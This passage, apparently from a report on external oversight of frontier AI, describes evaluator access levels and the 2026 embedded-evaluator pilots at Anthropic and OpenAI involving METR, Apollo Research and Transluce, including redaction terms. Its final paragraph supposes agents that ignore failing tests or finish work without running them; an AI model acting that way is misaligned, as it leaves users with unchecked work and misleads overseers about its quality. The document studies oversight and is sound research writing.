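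Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is within reach for frontier companies today. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's full access to the internals of a closed model. They recommend at least 20 business days for an evaluation, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and often amounts to sending the model questions and reading its answers.

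Both papers date from January 2026, and some evaluators have received more since. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its own scaffold (METR, 2026). Such a guide helps an evaluator test a setup closer to the product, although OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

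#### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

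In November, the first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A report on how often Anthropic's agents miss their own errors could be hard to verify for the same reason if its evidence revealed how an internal scaffold works.

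OpenAI announced its own pilot in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months examining the alignment of models in training, evaluation and internal use, which includes agents at work. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, had argued that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model.

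Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's part in more detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and review selected internal evaluations and many transcripts of past training and evaluation runs. The terms don't mention activations or scaffold design. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

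Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't meet that promise. Transluce will at least publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

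The transcripts may be the most useful part of these arrangements for studying self-monitoring. If they include tool results, an evaluator could count how often an agent ignored a failing test or finished without running one. To count the errors that no test exposed, the evaluator would also need a reliable way to tell whether the work was correct. However, these transcripts come from the developer's own runs. When a hotel buys its agent from a separate company that built the scaffold, the hotel or that company probably holds the records of the agent's missed checks, and an evaluator inside the model's developer may never see them.
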